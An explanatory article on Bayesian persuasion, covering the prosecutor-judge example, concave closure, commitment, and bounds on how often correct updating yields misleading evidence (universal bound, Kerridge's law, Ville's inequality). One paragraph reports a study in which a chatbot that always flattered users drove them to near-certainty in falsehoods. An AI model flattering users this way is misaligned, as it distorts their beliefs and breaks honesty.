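# Bayesian persuasion and deception: how accurate updating can still lead to the wrong action

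## What is Bayesian persuasion, and how does it work?

Bayesian persuasion is a model from economics and game theory of how a sender can influence a receiver's decision by controlling what the receiver learns. The sender chooses in advance a rule that turns the facts into evidence, and must pass on whatever evidence the rule produces. He offers no payment and makes no threat. The receiver knows the rule. She revises her beliefs by Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, and takes the action that looks best to her. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow gave the model its name and usual form in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). They found that the sender can gain even when the receiver reasons without error and knows that he designed the evidence to suit himself.

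### The prosecutor and the judge

Their example is a prosecutor (the sender) who wants a judge (the receiver) to convict a defendant. The state, meaning the fact the receiver is uncertain about, is either "guilty" or "innocent". Both start with a prior probability of guilt of 0.3. The judge gets utility 1 for convicting the guilty or acquitting the innocent, and 0 for either mistake. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty.

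If the judge's probability of guilt is μ, convicting gives her an expected utility of μ and acquitting gives her 1 − μ. So she convicts when μ is at least 0.5, and at 0.3 she acquits. The value 0.5 is her action threshold, the belief at which she switches to the action the sender wants.

The prosecutor's only lever is the investigation. He decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask an expert witness, and the law obliges him to report the full outcome. Formally, an investigation is a signaling scheme: a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each possible outcome. The particular outcome that the judge sees on one occasion is the realization. (Kamenica and Gentzkow call the whole rule a "signal", which invites confusion. "Signaling scheme" is the usual term among computer scientists.)

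If an investigation turns up the same findings for guilty and innocent defendants, the judge's probability of guilt stays at 0.3 and she convicts nobody. An investigation that always reveals the truth leads her to convict exactly the guilty, who are 30 percent of defendants. If the prosecutor announces "guilty" in every case, she acquits everyone. As Dughmi and Xu (2016) point out in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*, a judge who knows of this policy attaches no meaning to the announcement and falls back on her prior.

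To find the best scheme, take one with two realizations, "g" and "i". Let x be the probability that a guilty defendant produces "g", and y the probability that an innocent one does. After "g", Bayes' theorem gives the judge a posterior, her revised probability, of

P(guilty | g) = 0.3x / (0.3x + 0.7y).

This is at least 0.5 when 0.3x is at least 0.7y. The prosecutor wants "g" to come up as often as possible, so he maximizes 0.3x + 0.7y within that limit. Raising x produces more "g" directly and also allows a larger y, so he sets x = 1, and the guilty always produce "g". The largest y that the limit then allows is 3/7. If he went any higher, the posterior after "g" would fall below 0.5 and he would lose every conviction. The innocent therefore produce "g" with probability 3/7 and "i" with probability 4/7.

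In a run of 100 defendants with these proportions, the numbers come out as follows.

| | "g" | "i" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| All defendants | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Judge's posterior for guilt | 0.5 | 0 | |
| Verdict | convict | acquit | |

The judge convicts 60 percent of defendants, twice as many as under full disclosure, although she knows that 70 percent are innocent. She also knows that half of the people she convicts are innocent.

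The prosecutor's scheme works like a forensic test that never misses a guilty person and has a false positive rate of about 43 percent. A "g" from such a test is real evidence of guilt, because it is 7/3 times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if the defendant is innocent (1 divided by 3/7). This number is called the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the prior odds of guilt, 3 to 7, by 7/3 makes them exactly even, which is the minimum the prosecutor needs for a conviction.

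"Just strong enough" leaves the judge indifferent, and the calculation assumes that she then convicts. Dughmi and Xu avoid this assumption. In their version, the prior is 1/3, and the prosecutor claims guilt "just under half the time" when the defendant is innocent and wins just under two thirds of cases. The prosecutor here could likewise lower the 3/7 slightly, which would give the judge a strict reason to convict and barely reduce his conviction rate. This fix doesn't always work. In *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion*, Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024) change the example so that the judge can convict with either a life sentence or the death penalty, which she regards as equivalent. The prosecutor thinks the death penalty is immoral and would prefer an acquittal to it. The prior is 0.25. If the judge breaks ties in his favor, the usual scheme gives him an expected payoff of 0.5. If she breaks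 them against him, it gives him −0.5, and he would do better to reveal nothing. This happens because neither sentence is ever the judge's single best choice. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions, the usual answer holds under any tie-breaking rule as long as every action that is optimal for the receiver at some belief is uniquely optimal at some other belief. Almost all such problems meet this condition, including the original example.

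### From the example to the general model

The general model allows any finite number of states, a wide range of actions, and preferences for either party that may depend on the state. The two share a prior p(ω) over the states ω. The sender picks a scheme π, where π(s | ω) is the probability of realization s in state ω. The receiver sees both the scheme and the realization, forms her posterior

p(ω | s) = π(s | ω) p(ω) / Σ π(s | ω′) p(ω′),

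with the sum running over all states ω′, and takes the action with the highest expected utility at that posterior. The labels on the realizations do no work in this formula. Dughmi and Xu stress that a signal has no meaning beyond the posterior it induces; the prosecutor could swap the letters "g" and "i" throughout, and a judge who knew of the swap would reach the same verdicts.

The sender does not have to know the state either. In their survey *Information Design*, Bergemann and Morris (2019) note that a prosecutor may never learn whether the defendant is guilty but can still set up an investigation whose results depend on the defendant's guilt. They compare the prosecutor to a doctor who does not know what the patient has but can choose how precise a test to order.

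Since only posteriors matter, the sender's problem becomes a choice among sets of posteriors, each with a frequency attached. Which sets can he produce? He faces one restriction, which Kamenica and Gentzkow call Bayes plausibility: the posteriors, weighted by how often they occur, must average to the prior. In the example the judge ends at 0 in 40 percent of cases and at 0.5 in 60 percent, and

0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

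The restriction follows from the posterior formula. The frequency of s times the posterior p(ω | s) equals π(s | ω) p(ω). Summing this over all realizations s gives the prior p(ω), because the probabilities π(s | ω) sum to 1 in each state. So no scheme can raise the judge's probability of guilt on average, and any scheme that raises it in some cases must lower it in others.

Bayes plausibility also implies that no investigation can lead the judge to convict in more than 60 percent of cases. Suppose she convicts in a share q of cases. Her posterior is at least 0.5 in each of them, so they contribute at least 0.5q to the average posterior, which must equal the prior of 0.3. Hence q cannot exceed 0.6, however many realizations the prosecutor uses.

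The less obvious half of the result is that nothing else restricts him. Take any set of posteriors that averages to the prior, and let τ(s) be the frequency the sender wants for the posterior p(ω | s). The scheme

π(s | ω) = τ(s) p(ω | s) / p(ω)

produces exactly that set. Its entries are never negative, and in each state they sum to 1 precisely because the posteriors average to the prior. Putting the example's numbers in recovers the prosecutor's scheme. A guilty defendant produces "g" with probability 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.3 = 1, and an innocent one with probability 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.7 = 3/7. The sender can therefore decide first where he wants the receiver's beliefs to land, and work out the evidence afterwards.

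### Evidence as a recommendation

Although a real investigation can have thousands of possible outcomes, the sender in the model never needs more outcomes, or "realizations", than the receiver has actions. Suppose several realizations all lead the judge to convict, and the prosecutor replaces them with a single message, "convict". Her posterior after the merged message is a weighted average of her earlier posteriors. Convicting was optimal at each of those posteriors, and her expected utility from any action is linear in her belief, so convicting is still optimal at the average. The merger therefore doesn't change any verdict. Kamenica and Gentzkow call a scheme "straightforward" when each realization is a recommended action and the receiver always follows it.

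This turns the design of evidence into a search for recommendations that a rational receiver would obey. Bergemann and Morris call the requirement obedience and work it out for a government that wants a firm to invest. The state is good or bad with equal probability. Investing earns the firm 0.55 in the good state and loses it 1 in the bad state, while staying out earns 0, so without further information the firm stays out. Let the government recommend investment with probability G in the good state and B in the bad one. The firm obeys if

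½ × 0.55 × G − ½ × B ≥ 0,

that is, if B is no more than 0.55 times G. (A second constraint, for the advice to stay out, holds automatically once this one does.) The best the government can do is to recommend investment always in the good state and 55 percent of the time in the bad one, which brings the overall probability of investment to 77.5 percent. The prosecutor's condition that 0.3x be at least 0.7y was an obedience constraint of the same sort. Because such constraints are linear in the probabilities, a computer can find the best scheme by linear programming, a routine method for maximizing a linear quantity under linear limits.

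The firm is harder to influence if it has its own information. Bergemann and Morris give it a private signal that is correct with probability q. At q = 0.6 nothing changes, because a signal that weak would not have changed the firm's decision by itself. As q rises, the government can bring about a smaller range of outcomes, and at q = 1 the firm does what is best for it in each state.

Recommendations can also influence a choice between several options. Dughmi and Xu describe a financial adviser whose client must pick one of two stocks. Each stock is independently of low, moderate or high type with equal probability, and its short-term return is 0, slightly more than 1, or 2, respectively. In the long term, a moderate stock returns 1 and the others return 0. The client cares about the short term and the adviser about the long term. If the adviser reveals both types, the client picks a high-type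 stock whenever there is one, and the expected long-term return is 1/3. Saying nothing also gives 1/3. The adviser does better by recommending the moderate stock when there is exactly one, and otherwise recommending a stock at random. The client does better by following the recommendation than by choosing the other stock. When exactly one stock is moderate, the recommended stock returns slightly more than 1, while the other is equally likely to return 0 or 2, an average of 1. In all other cases the recommendation is random, so both stocks have the same expected return. The client now ends up with a moderate stock whenever one exists, which raises the expected long-term return to 5/9.

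### The concave closure

Kamenica and Gentzkow also show how to read the sender's best payoff from a graph. The horizontal axis shows the judge's probability of guilt, μ, and the vertical axis shows the prosecutor's payoff at that belief. The graph is a step function, with a payoff of 0 when μ is below 0.5 and 1 when it is 0.5 or higher.

A scheme with two realizations picks two points on this graph. The two beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, have to average to the prior, and the prosecutor's expected payoff is the average of the two heights with the same weights. So the expected payoff is the height of the line joining the two points, measured at the prior. The prosecutor wants that line to be as high as possible at 0.3. The best line runs from (0, 0) to the corner of the step at (0.5, 1), and its height at 0.3 is 0.6.

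Repeating this for every prior traces out the concave closure of the payoff graph. A function is concave if its graph never dips below a straight line between two of its points, and the concave closure is the smallest concave function that is never below the original. For the prosecutor, it equals 2μ up to 0.5 and stays at 1 from there on. Its height at the prior is the highest payoff any scheme can give him. He gains from persuasion exactly when the closure lies above the step at the prior, which here means every prior strictly between 0 and 0.5. From 0.5 upwards, the judge convicts without further information, and providing any could only hurt the prosecutor.

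The gap between the step and the closure comes from the flat stretch on the left. When an investigation clears someone, the judge's belief falls from 0.3 to 0, but the prosecutor loses nothing, because the judge would have acquitted anyway. When it incriminates someone, her belief rises across the threshold and he wins a case. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that the sender is sure to benefit if there is some belief he would want to share with the receiver if he held it himself, and if the receiver's preferred action at the prior beats every alternative by a clear margin, so that a small change of belief does not alter it. With finitely many actions, the second condition holds at almost every prior.

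The prosecutor gains from a partly informative investigation because of the shape of his payoff, and in particular the judge's sharp threshold. If a sender's payoff is instead concave in the receiver's belief, he should reveal nothing, and if it is convex (curving upward), he should reveal everything. In one of Kamenica and Gentzkow's applications, a lobbying group commissions a study for a politician who wants to set the socially best policy. The group's ideal policy is a weighted average of the socially best policy, with weight α, and a fixed extreme, with weight 1 − α. Its payoff is convex when α is above one half and concave when α is below, so the group commissions either a fully revealing study or none. Industry-funded research often looks slanted, which neither case predicts. Kamenica and Gentzkow conclude that if slanted studies do benefit lobbyists, then probably the intended audience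 is not fully rational, the lobbyists cannot bind themselves not to distort results, or the payoffs differ from those in the example.

### Two marks of an optimal scheme

The prosecutor's scheme has two features that carry over to optimal schemes in general. First, when the judge acquits, which is the action the prosecutor likes least, she is certain that acquittal is right. If a few guilty defendants produced "i", the prosecutor could reassign them to "g". That would add convictions and strengthen "g" as evidence of guilt, so the original scheme could not have been optimal. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that whenever an optimal scheme leads the receiver to take the sender's least preferred action, she is certain that the action is correct. She may still be unsure of the exact state if that action is best in several states.

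The second is that the judge is exactly indifferent when she convicts. If she strictly preferred to convict after "g", the prosecutor could let a few more of the innocent produce "g" and she would still convict. In general, with finitely many actions, whenever an optimal scheme that benefits the sender leaves the receiver with an interior posterior (one that rules out no state), she is indifferent between two actions. The proof excludes a special case in which the sender himself is indifferent about which action she takes. The property also fails if the receiver holds private information, because the sender then no longer knows exactly where her threshold lies.

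Kamenica and Gentzkow consider a firm that decides how much a customer can learn from a trial before buying, when her default is not to buy. The firm's best trial leaves some customers sure the product is wrong for them and the rest barely willing to buy. A car dealer, for example, might tell certain buyers frankly that a model is not for them. This makes him more credible to everyone else, which raises their willingness to pay, ideally just enough that they buy.

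### What commitment means

All of this depends on the sender committing to the scheme before he knows the state. Afterwards, he can neither depart from it nor hide the realization. Bergemann and Morris identify this timing as what distinguishes the model from cheap talk, where the sender already knows the state when he chooses a costless message and no scheme binds him. Once an investigation has come out "i", the prosecutor would prefer to report "g". If he could, he would report "g" every time, so the report would carry no information and the judge would acquit everyone.

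*Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) shows that, for almost all preferences, the sender gains from being able to commit if and only if his best scheme involves randomization. The prosecutor's scheme does, since it assigns identical innocent defendants to "g" or "i" by chance.

Kamenica and Gentzkow concede that the assumption is strong, but argue that it is weaker than it looks. The sender need not be able to find out the whole truth, because one can define the state as the result of the most informative investigation he can run. The scheme is then a choice of how far to blur that result. He also has no reason to keep investigating after an unhelpful finding, because under an optimal scheme he never gains from generating more information. Nor does he need to be forced to disclose what he finds. The possible outcomes are the same if he may stay silent or vague, so long as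 any claim he makes is verifiable and the judge knows which investigation he ran.

They also list institutions that in their view supply commitment, or something close to it:

- **Legal duty.** In *Brady v. Maryland* the US Supreme Court ruled that a prosecutor who withholds material evidence favorable to the accused violates due process. He will volunteer the unfavorable evidence anyway, so between them law and self-interest bring everything out.
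- **Fixed disclosure rules.** A school that knows its students' marks in detail can adopt a coarse grading policy, and a rating agency can settle on a scoring procedure for hospitals.
- **Organizational procedure.** Firms bind themselves, by contract or reputation, to the information they will seek for performance reviews, and university departments do the same for tenure decisions.
- **Public registration.** Major biomedical journals consider a randomized trial only if its researchers registered it before enrolling anyone, and drug companies have to submit their trial designs to the US Food and Drug Administration in advance.
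- **Direct observation.** A soft drink maker runs a public taste test, or a software company hands out a limited trial version, and the receiver watches the evidence appear.

Trial registration comes closest to the model, since it fixes the design in public before any data exist. *Brady* governs only what a prosecutor does with evidence he has already found, whereas the judge in the model also knows how the prosecutor decided what to look for, which a real judge may not. Kamenica and Gentzkow also note that the example needs the prosecutor to control all the evidence, and that an unexpected witness would break that control.

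Even when the sender cannot commit, the model gives an upper bound on the sender's gain. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender who can commit gains at least as much as in any other communication game with the same preferences and prior. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) describes conditions under which a sender who cannot commit reaches the same bound.

### The debt to Aumann and Maschler

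The mathematics predates the prosecutor example by several decades. Between 1966 and 1968, the game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, partly with Richard Stearns, wrote a series of reports for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The reports circulated as hard-to-find typescripts until 1995, when they were collected in the book *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*. In his review of the book, Sorin recalls knowing them only by agency codes until a colleague gave him copies. Forges (2019), in *Games with incomplete information*, describes the practical worry behind the reports, which was that American forces would reveal their secret information by using it, and that this could prove disastrous in the long run.

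Aumann and Maschler studied two opponents who play the same game repeatedly, where only one of them knows which game it is. Payoffs are long-run averages, so the informed player's early moves don't affect his payoff and he can use them purely as signals. With these signals, he can move his opponent's beliefs to any set of posteriors that averages to the prior. This is the result about Bayes-plausible posteriors above, which game theorists call the splitting lemma. *Feasible Conditional Belief Distributions* (2023) traces it back to the statistician David Blackwell in 1951. The most the informed player can secure in the long run is the concave closure, evaluated at the prior, of the payoff he would get by ignoring his information. Aumann and Maschler called taking this closure "concavification".

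The second half of that result, that the informed player can guarantee himself no more, has no counterpart in Bayesian persuasion, and Forges regards it as the harder part. In her example, at even prior odds, the informed player can guarantee himself 1 if the game is played once but only 1/2 if it is repeated forever, because his opponent learns from his moves over time.

Forges also disputes how Kamenica and Gentzkow describe the connection. They wrote that Aumann and Maschler's problem is mathematically analogous to theirs, partly because Nash equilibria, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone, "implicitly allow for commitment". Forges adds a "[sic]" when quoting that phrase. The informed player in a repeated game knows the state and picks each move to suit himself, so he is not bound to a scheme. When the two players' interests are not directly opposed, he will mix between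 two signals in a given state only if both bring him the same payoff. The prosecutor's payoffs are unequal when the defendant is innocent (1 from "g" and 0 from "i"), so he sends "i" four times in seven only because he has committed to doing so.

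## How can correct updating lead to the wrong action, and how often?

Under the prosecutor's best scheme, the judge convicts 30 innocent people out of every 100 defendants. She makes no other mistakes, and these 30 convictions are the prosecutor's entire gain over full disclosure.

In each of these 30 cases, the defendant is innocent, but observing "g" lowers the judge's probability of innocence from 0.7 to 0.5, just far enough for her to convict instead of acquit. A realization is misleading when it lowers the receiver's probability for the true state, as "g" does here. When the defendant is guilty, "g" is not misleading, because it raises her probability of guilt from 0.3 to 0.5. The judge sees only "g", so she cannot tell whether it is misleading.

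Her reasoning is correct. Of the 60 defendants who produce "g", 30 are guilty, so 0.5 is the right probability for someone about whom she knows only the prior and the "g". The prosecutor's motive led him to choose a test with a false positive rate of 3/7, and she already used that rate when she applied Bayes' theorem. If she discounted the evidence again because he chose the test, her probability of guilt for these 60 people would be too low.

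Misleading evidence and wrong actions don't always go together. Suppose an investigation raises the judge's probability of guilt from 0.3 to 0.4, which is still below her threshold for convicting. If the defendant is innocent, the evidence is misleading but harmless, because she acquits anyway. If the defendant is guilty, the evidence moves her closer to the truth, but she still wrongly acquits. The prosecutor's scheme produces neither case because it leaves her probability of guilt at either 0 or exactly her threshold, so whenever it misleads her, it also changes her verdict.

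### Averages over all cases and within one state

Bayes plausibility does not rule out such losses, because it requires only that the posteriors average to the prior across all 100 defendants.

Someone who already knew that the defendant was innocent would expect the judge's belief to shift. He would average only over the realizations that innocent defendants produce:

4/7 × 1 + 3/7 × 0.5 = 11/14, or about 0.786.

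On average, the evidence moves the judge's belief about innocent people closer to the truth, but for three in seven of them it moves her belief further away.

| Defendants | Prior probability of innocence | Mean posterior of innocence |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| The 70 innocent | 0.7 | 0.786 |
| The 30 guilty | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| The 30 innocent who produce "g" | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The improvement among the innocent is no accident of these numbers. Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, prove that within any true state the receiver's mean posterior for that state is at least her prior. Their proof starts with logarithms. Let π be the prior probability of the true state, ρ(s) the probability of realization s in that state, and λ(s) the probability of s overall. By Bayes' theorem the posterior after s is πρ(s)/λ(s). Its logarithm, averaged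 over the realizations that the true state produces, is

Σ ρ(s) ln[πρ(s)/λ(s)] = ln π + Σ ρ(s) ln[ρ(s)/λ(s)].

It remains to show that the last sum is not negative. The logarithm is a concave function, so the average of some logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality). Applied to the inverted ratio, this gives

Σ ρ(s) ln[λ(s)/ρ(s)] ≤ ln Σ λ(s) ≤ ln 1 = 0,

where the sums run over the realizations that can occur in the true state. Turning the ratio back over reverses the sign, so the sum in question is at least zero and the mean log posterior is at least ln π. A second use of Jensen's inequality gives the result for the plain average, because the logarithm of the mean posterior is at least the mean of the log posteriors. Both results hold with equality only when the evidence is uninformative about the state.

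The log version is stronger. The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so sometimes leaving the receiver almost certain of a falsehood would sharply lower the average. The theorem therefore limits how often a scheme can do this. For the innocent defendants, the mean log posterior is 3/7 × ln 0.5, or about −0.297, which is above the log prior of about −0.357.

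Francetich and Kreps asked a substantial number of economists and statisticians whether they knew the result. None did, and none was surprised by it. They then found essentially the same theorem in a 1965 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors*. Good states it for the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which he calls the weight of evidence. The expected weight of evidence in favor of a true hypothesis is positive unless the experiment is irrelevant. He attributes the theorem to Alan Turing, whose main statistical assistant he had been in 1941. Turing had used expected weights of evidence to evaluate Banburismus, a wartime code-breaking procedure, before anyone ran it (Good 1979, *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II*). Good adds that the inequality itself is older and appears in a 1902 book by the physicist J. Willard Gibbs.

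Evidence can raise a person's probability for the truth on average and still be likely to lower it in a single case. Francetich and Kreps imagine that Alice has a die that is probably fair but has a 0.1 chance of being loaded. A loaded die shows a five with probability 1/5 instead of 1/6, and each other face with probability 4/25. If the die is in fact loaded and she throws it once, she has a 0.8 chance of seeing something other than a five, which misleads her by lowering her probability that it is loaded from 0.1 to about 0.096. She has a 0.2 chance of seeing a five, which raises that probability to about 0.118. The mean of her posterior probability is 0.1006, barely above where she started.

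*Posterior Probabilities* (Hart and Rinott, 2020) describes the whole distribution behind this average. If the prior probability of a state is p, a posterior of q for that state is q/p times as frequent when the state is true as it is overall. Across all defendants, the judge's probability of innocence ends at 0.5 in 60 percent of cases. Among innocent defendants, it does so in 60 percent times 0.5/0.7, or 3/7 (about 43 percent) of cases. The lower the posterior, the smaller this ratio, so a posterior of 0 for the true state never occurs, but a posterior of 0.5 can still occur often.

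The same relation gives the size of the average gain. When a state is true, its mean posterior exceeds its prior by the variance of the posterior over all cases, divided by the prior. For innocence this is 0.06/0.7, or about 0.086. More informative evidence spreads the posteriors further apart, so it raises the probability of the true state more on average. In *Information Validates the Prior*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020) prove a related result for an observer who doesn't know the truth. With two states, an observer who thinks innocence is more likely than the judge does will expect evidence to raise the judge's probability of innocence, and more informative evidence to raise it more.

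The guarantee must be applied carefully when there are more than two states. Suppose that 40 of the 70 innocent defendants have an alibi, and that the other 30 and all the guilty defendants have none. The prosecutor investigates only alibis. Sixty defendants have no alibi, half of them are guilty, and the judge convicts all 60. She convicts as many people as before, but which innocent people she convicts now depends on whether they have an alibi, not on chance. For every innocent defendant without an alibi, the probability she assigns to innocence falls from 0.7 to 0.5.

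This doesn't contradict the theorem. The full truth about such a person is "innocent and without an alibi", and her probability for that rises from 0.3 to 0.5. For the innocent as a whole, the mean posterior probability of innocence is still 11/14. Hart and Rinott warn of a similar effect, using an example with three equally likely states. An observer who knows the true state expects the receiver's probability for a pair of states that includes it to fall from 0.667 to about 0.657. A sender can therefore choose evidence that reliably misleads the receiver about a subgroup on the question that matters for her decision, even though her beliefs, averaged over the larger group, move towards the truth.

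### A ceiling on misleading evidence

The averages don't measure how often a given error can occur. Pruss (2012), in *How likely am I to be misled?*, shows that this frequency depends on the size of the error. He describes a slightly biased machine that picks a number from 1 to 100. It picks 1 with probability 2/100 and the other numbers equally often. Someone who wants to know whether the machine is biased runs it once. There is a 98 percent chance that some other number comes up, which is extremely weak evidence that the machine is fair. If she started at even odds, her probability that it is biased falls only to about 0.497.

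Strong evidence for a falsehood has to be rarer. Consider all the realizations that are at least k times as probable under some false hypothesis as under the truth. For each of them,

P(s | truth) ≤ P(s | false hypothesis) / k.

Adding these up gives a total probability of at most 1/k on the left, because the probabilities on the right belong to a single distribution and so sum to at most 1. This result, called the universal bound, means that when a hypothesis is true, evidence favoring a particular false one by a factor of k or more turns up with probability at most 1/k. Good includes it in his list and credits a G. C. Wall with pointing it out to him in 1949. The statistician Richard Royall later studied it closely, and Pruss refers readers to Royall's book *Statistical Evidence* for a proof.

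The judge convicts only if the evidence favors guilt by a factor of at least 7/3. By the bound, no investigation can lead her to convict more than 3/7 of innocent defendants, and the prosecutor's scheme reaches that limit.

The scheme reaches the limit because both bounds in the derivation hold with equality. The realization "g" favors guilt by a factor of exactly 7/3, and guilty defendants produce it with probability 1. These equalities correspond to two properties of an optimal scheme that Kamenica and Gentzkow identify. The judge is indifferent between the two verdicts when she convicts, and certain of innocence when she acquits.

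The bound follows from Turing's observation that the likelihood ratio against a true hypothesis averages exactly 1, provided that every possible result has some chance of occurring under the truth. Among innocent defendants, the ratio in favor of guilt is 7/3 with probability 3/7 and 0 with probability 4/7, which averages to 1. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative and averages 1 can reach k at most 1/k of the time. Because the average is fixed, the prosecutor gets the most innocent defendants convicted by giving some of them a ratio just high enough for conviction and the rest a ratio of 0.

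One can also state the bound in terms of posteriors. Fowlie (2021), in *Derivation of Kerridge's law*, extends a result that D. Kerridge published in 1963 to any prior. The probability that the receiver's posterior for the truth ends at r or below is at most

r/(1 − r) × prior odds in favor of the false hypotheses.

For an innocent defendant and r = 0.5, this is 1 × 3/7. A person who starts at even odds has at most a 1 in 9 chance of dropping to a probability of 0.1, as Pruss also calculates. Francetich and Kreps derive a looser limit from the log version of their theorem. Under their limit, the judge's probability of innocence could fall to 0.5 for up to 51 percent of innocent defendants, and to 0.01 for up to 7.7 percent. The corresponding limits under Kerridge's law are 43 percent and 0.43 percent.

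These results, including the ceiling, hold only if the receiver has the right likelihoods, which in the persuasion model means that she knows the scheme. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which users mistook a chatbot that always flattered them for an impartial one. They became 99 percent sure of a falsehood in half of all conversations. With correct likelihoods and the same even prior, that would happen in at most 1 in 99.

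### Other priors and thresholds

The same reasoning works for any prior probability of guilt p and any action threshold t above it. The prosecutor again makes every guilty defendant produce "g", and adds innocent ones until the judge's posterior after "g" is exactly t. Let q be the share of all defendants who produce "g". A share t of them are guilty, and they include every guilty defendant there is, so qt = p. Hence:

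- The judge convicts a share p/t of all defendants.
- A share 1 − t of the people she convicts are innocent.
- She convicts a share p(1 − t) / [t(1 − p)] of the innocent.

The last formula comes from subtracting the share of defendants who are guilty, p, from the share who are convicted, p/t, and dividing the result by the share who are innocent, 1 − p. It also equals the universal bound. To move the judge from odds of p/(1 − p) to odds of t/(1 − t), the evidence must favor guilt by a factor of t(1 − p) / [p(1 − t)], and the formula is 1 divided by that factor.

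A judge who regards convicting an innocent person as nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one will convict only if the probability of guilt is at least 0.9. With the prior still at 0.3, she needs evidence that favors guilt by a factor of 21, so the prosecutor can get her to convict one in 21 innocent defendants. Out of 2,100 defendants, 630 are guilty and 1,470 are innocent. She convicts all of the guilty and 70 of the innocent, so 10 percent of her 700 convictions are wrong. The prosecutor's conviction rate is now 33.3 percent, slightly higher than the 30 percent he would get from full disclosure.

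| Action threshold | Factor needed | Convictions among all defendants | Innocent share of the convictions | Convictions among the innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7/3 | 60% | 50% | 3 in 7 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 40% | 25% | 1 in 7 |
| 0.9 | 21 | 33.3% | 10% | 1 in 21 |
| 0.99 | 231 | 30.3% | 1% | 1 in 231 |

If the judge knows the scheme and never convicts with a posterior below t, a share of at most 1 − t of the people she convicts are innocent, whatever the prior. But a high threshold gives much less protection to an innocent person who already looks guilty. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and the prior probability of guilt is 0.8. The evidence then has to favor guilt by a factor of only 2.25, and the prosecutor can get four in nine innocent defendants convicted, a higher share than with a prior of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5.

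As the prior probability of guilt approaches the threshold for conviction, the share of innocent defendants the judge convicts approaches 1, while the evidence against each of them shrinks to almost nothing. As with Pruss's machine, the judge's belief moves only slightly, but here that is enough to change the verdict.

### Many messages instead of one

So far the judge has seen a single realization. A prosecutor who runs a long series of tests gains nothing if he fixes their number in advance, because the whole series can be treated as one large experiment whose realization is the complete list of results, and the universal bound applies to it directly. If he can stop when the results suit him, a further argument is needed, because the judge's belief has many chances to cross the threshold.

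Let L be the likelihood ratio in favor of guilt after the results so far. It starts at 1. Suppose the defendant is innocent. A new result x multiplies L by

P(x | past results, guilty) / P(x | past results, innocent).

The average of the new ratio for an innocent defendant weights each possible x by its probability given innocence. That probability cancels the denominator, leaving L times the sum of P(x | past results, guilty). The sum is 1, or less if some results are impossible for the innocent, so L never rises on average, whatever has happened before. If the sum is always 1, L is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its current one. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) uses this cancellation to prove that the odds against a true hypothesis are a martingale.

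Now suppose the prosecutor stops as soon as L reaches some value k, or after N tests if it hasn't. Since L never rises on average, its mean when he stops is still at most 1. L is at least k if it reached k and at least 0 otherwise, so k times the probability of reaching k within N tests is at most 1. This holds for every N, so the probability that L *ever* reaches k is at most 1/k. This is Ville's inequality, which *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) traces to work by Jean Ville in 1939. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes it as Markov's inequality extended to all times at once.

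For the judge, k is 7/3 and the ceiling is 3/7, the same as with one message. The prosecutor can run as many tests as he likes, choose each one based on earlier results and stop at any point, but he cannot get more than 3/7 of innocent defendants convicted as long as the judge sees every result and knows which test produced it.

The prosecutor can raise his conviction rate just by choosing when to stop testing. Suppose each test gives the right answer two thirds of the time, for guilty and innocent defendants alike. An incriminating result then doubles the odds of guilt, and an exonerating one halves them. The judge convicts if the results together multiply the odds by at least 7/3. Because each result changes the odds by a factor of 2, they first pass this threshold when they have been multiplied by 4, which takes two more incriminating results than exonerating ones. If the prosecutor can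 keep testing indefinitely, every guilty defendant eventually reaches this point, and so does one innocent defendant in four. He therefore obtains convictions in 47.5 percent of cases, compared with 30 percent under full disclosure.

The gap between 1/4 and 3/7 has an exact explanation. De la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, turn the inequality into an equation:

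1 = k × P(L reaches k) + overshoot + decrease + remainder.

The overshoot is the average amount by which L exceeds k when it crosses, counting 0 for cases that never cross. The decrease is the total expected fall in L before crossing, which is zero here. The remainder is the average value of L in the cases that never cross, counting 0 for those that do, and it equals the probability that a *guilty* defendant escapes conviction. With unlimited testing, the first term is 7/3 × 1/4 = 7/12, and the overshoot accounts for the other 5/12. The evidence is then stronger than the prosecutor needs, because the judge convicts with a posterior of 12/19, or about 0.63, when 0.5 would have been enough. If the prosecutor can run only two tests, the judge convicts one innocent defendant in nine, and the remainder is 5/9 because that share of guilty defendants escapes conviction. The optimal one-message scheme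 has no overshoot, decrease or remainder, so the first term is 1.

Weaker tests overshoot the threshold less. If each test is right only 51 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio climbs in steps of about 4 percent, so it ends up barely above the threshold. A patient prosecutor then convicts about 41.5 percent of the innocent, close to the ceiling of 42.9 percent. In the limit of continuous evidence, Ville's inequality can hold with equality. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* gives the example of a martingale driven by Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk.

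Brocas and Carrillo study this kind of influence, in which one party controls only how long a public flow of information continues. Their example is a committee chairman who can continue a discussion or end it and call a vote. In a USC news release about the work, Brocas advises giving the other party enough information to reach a certain level of confidence and then stopping, because more information might lower that confidence. The release describes a drug company that must publish the findings of all its studies. If preliminary trials show no short-term side effects, the company can release the drug without first running follow-up trials.

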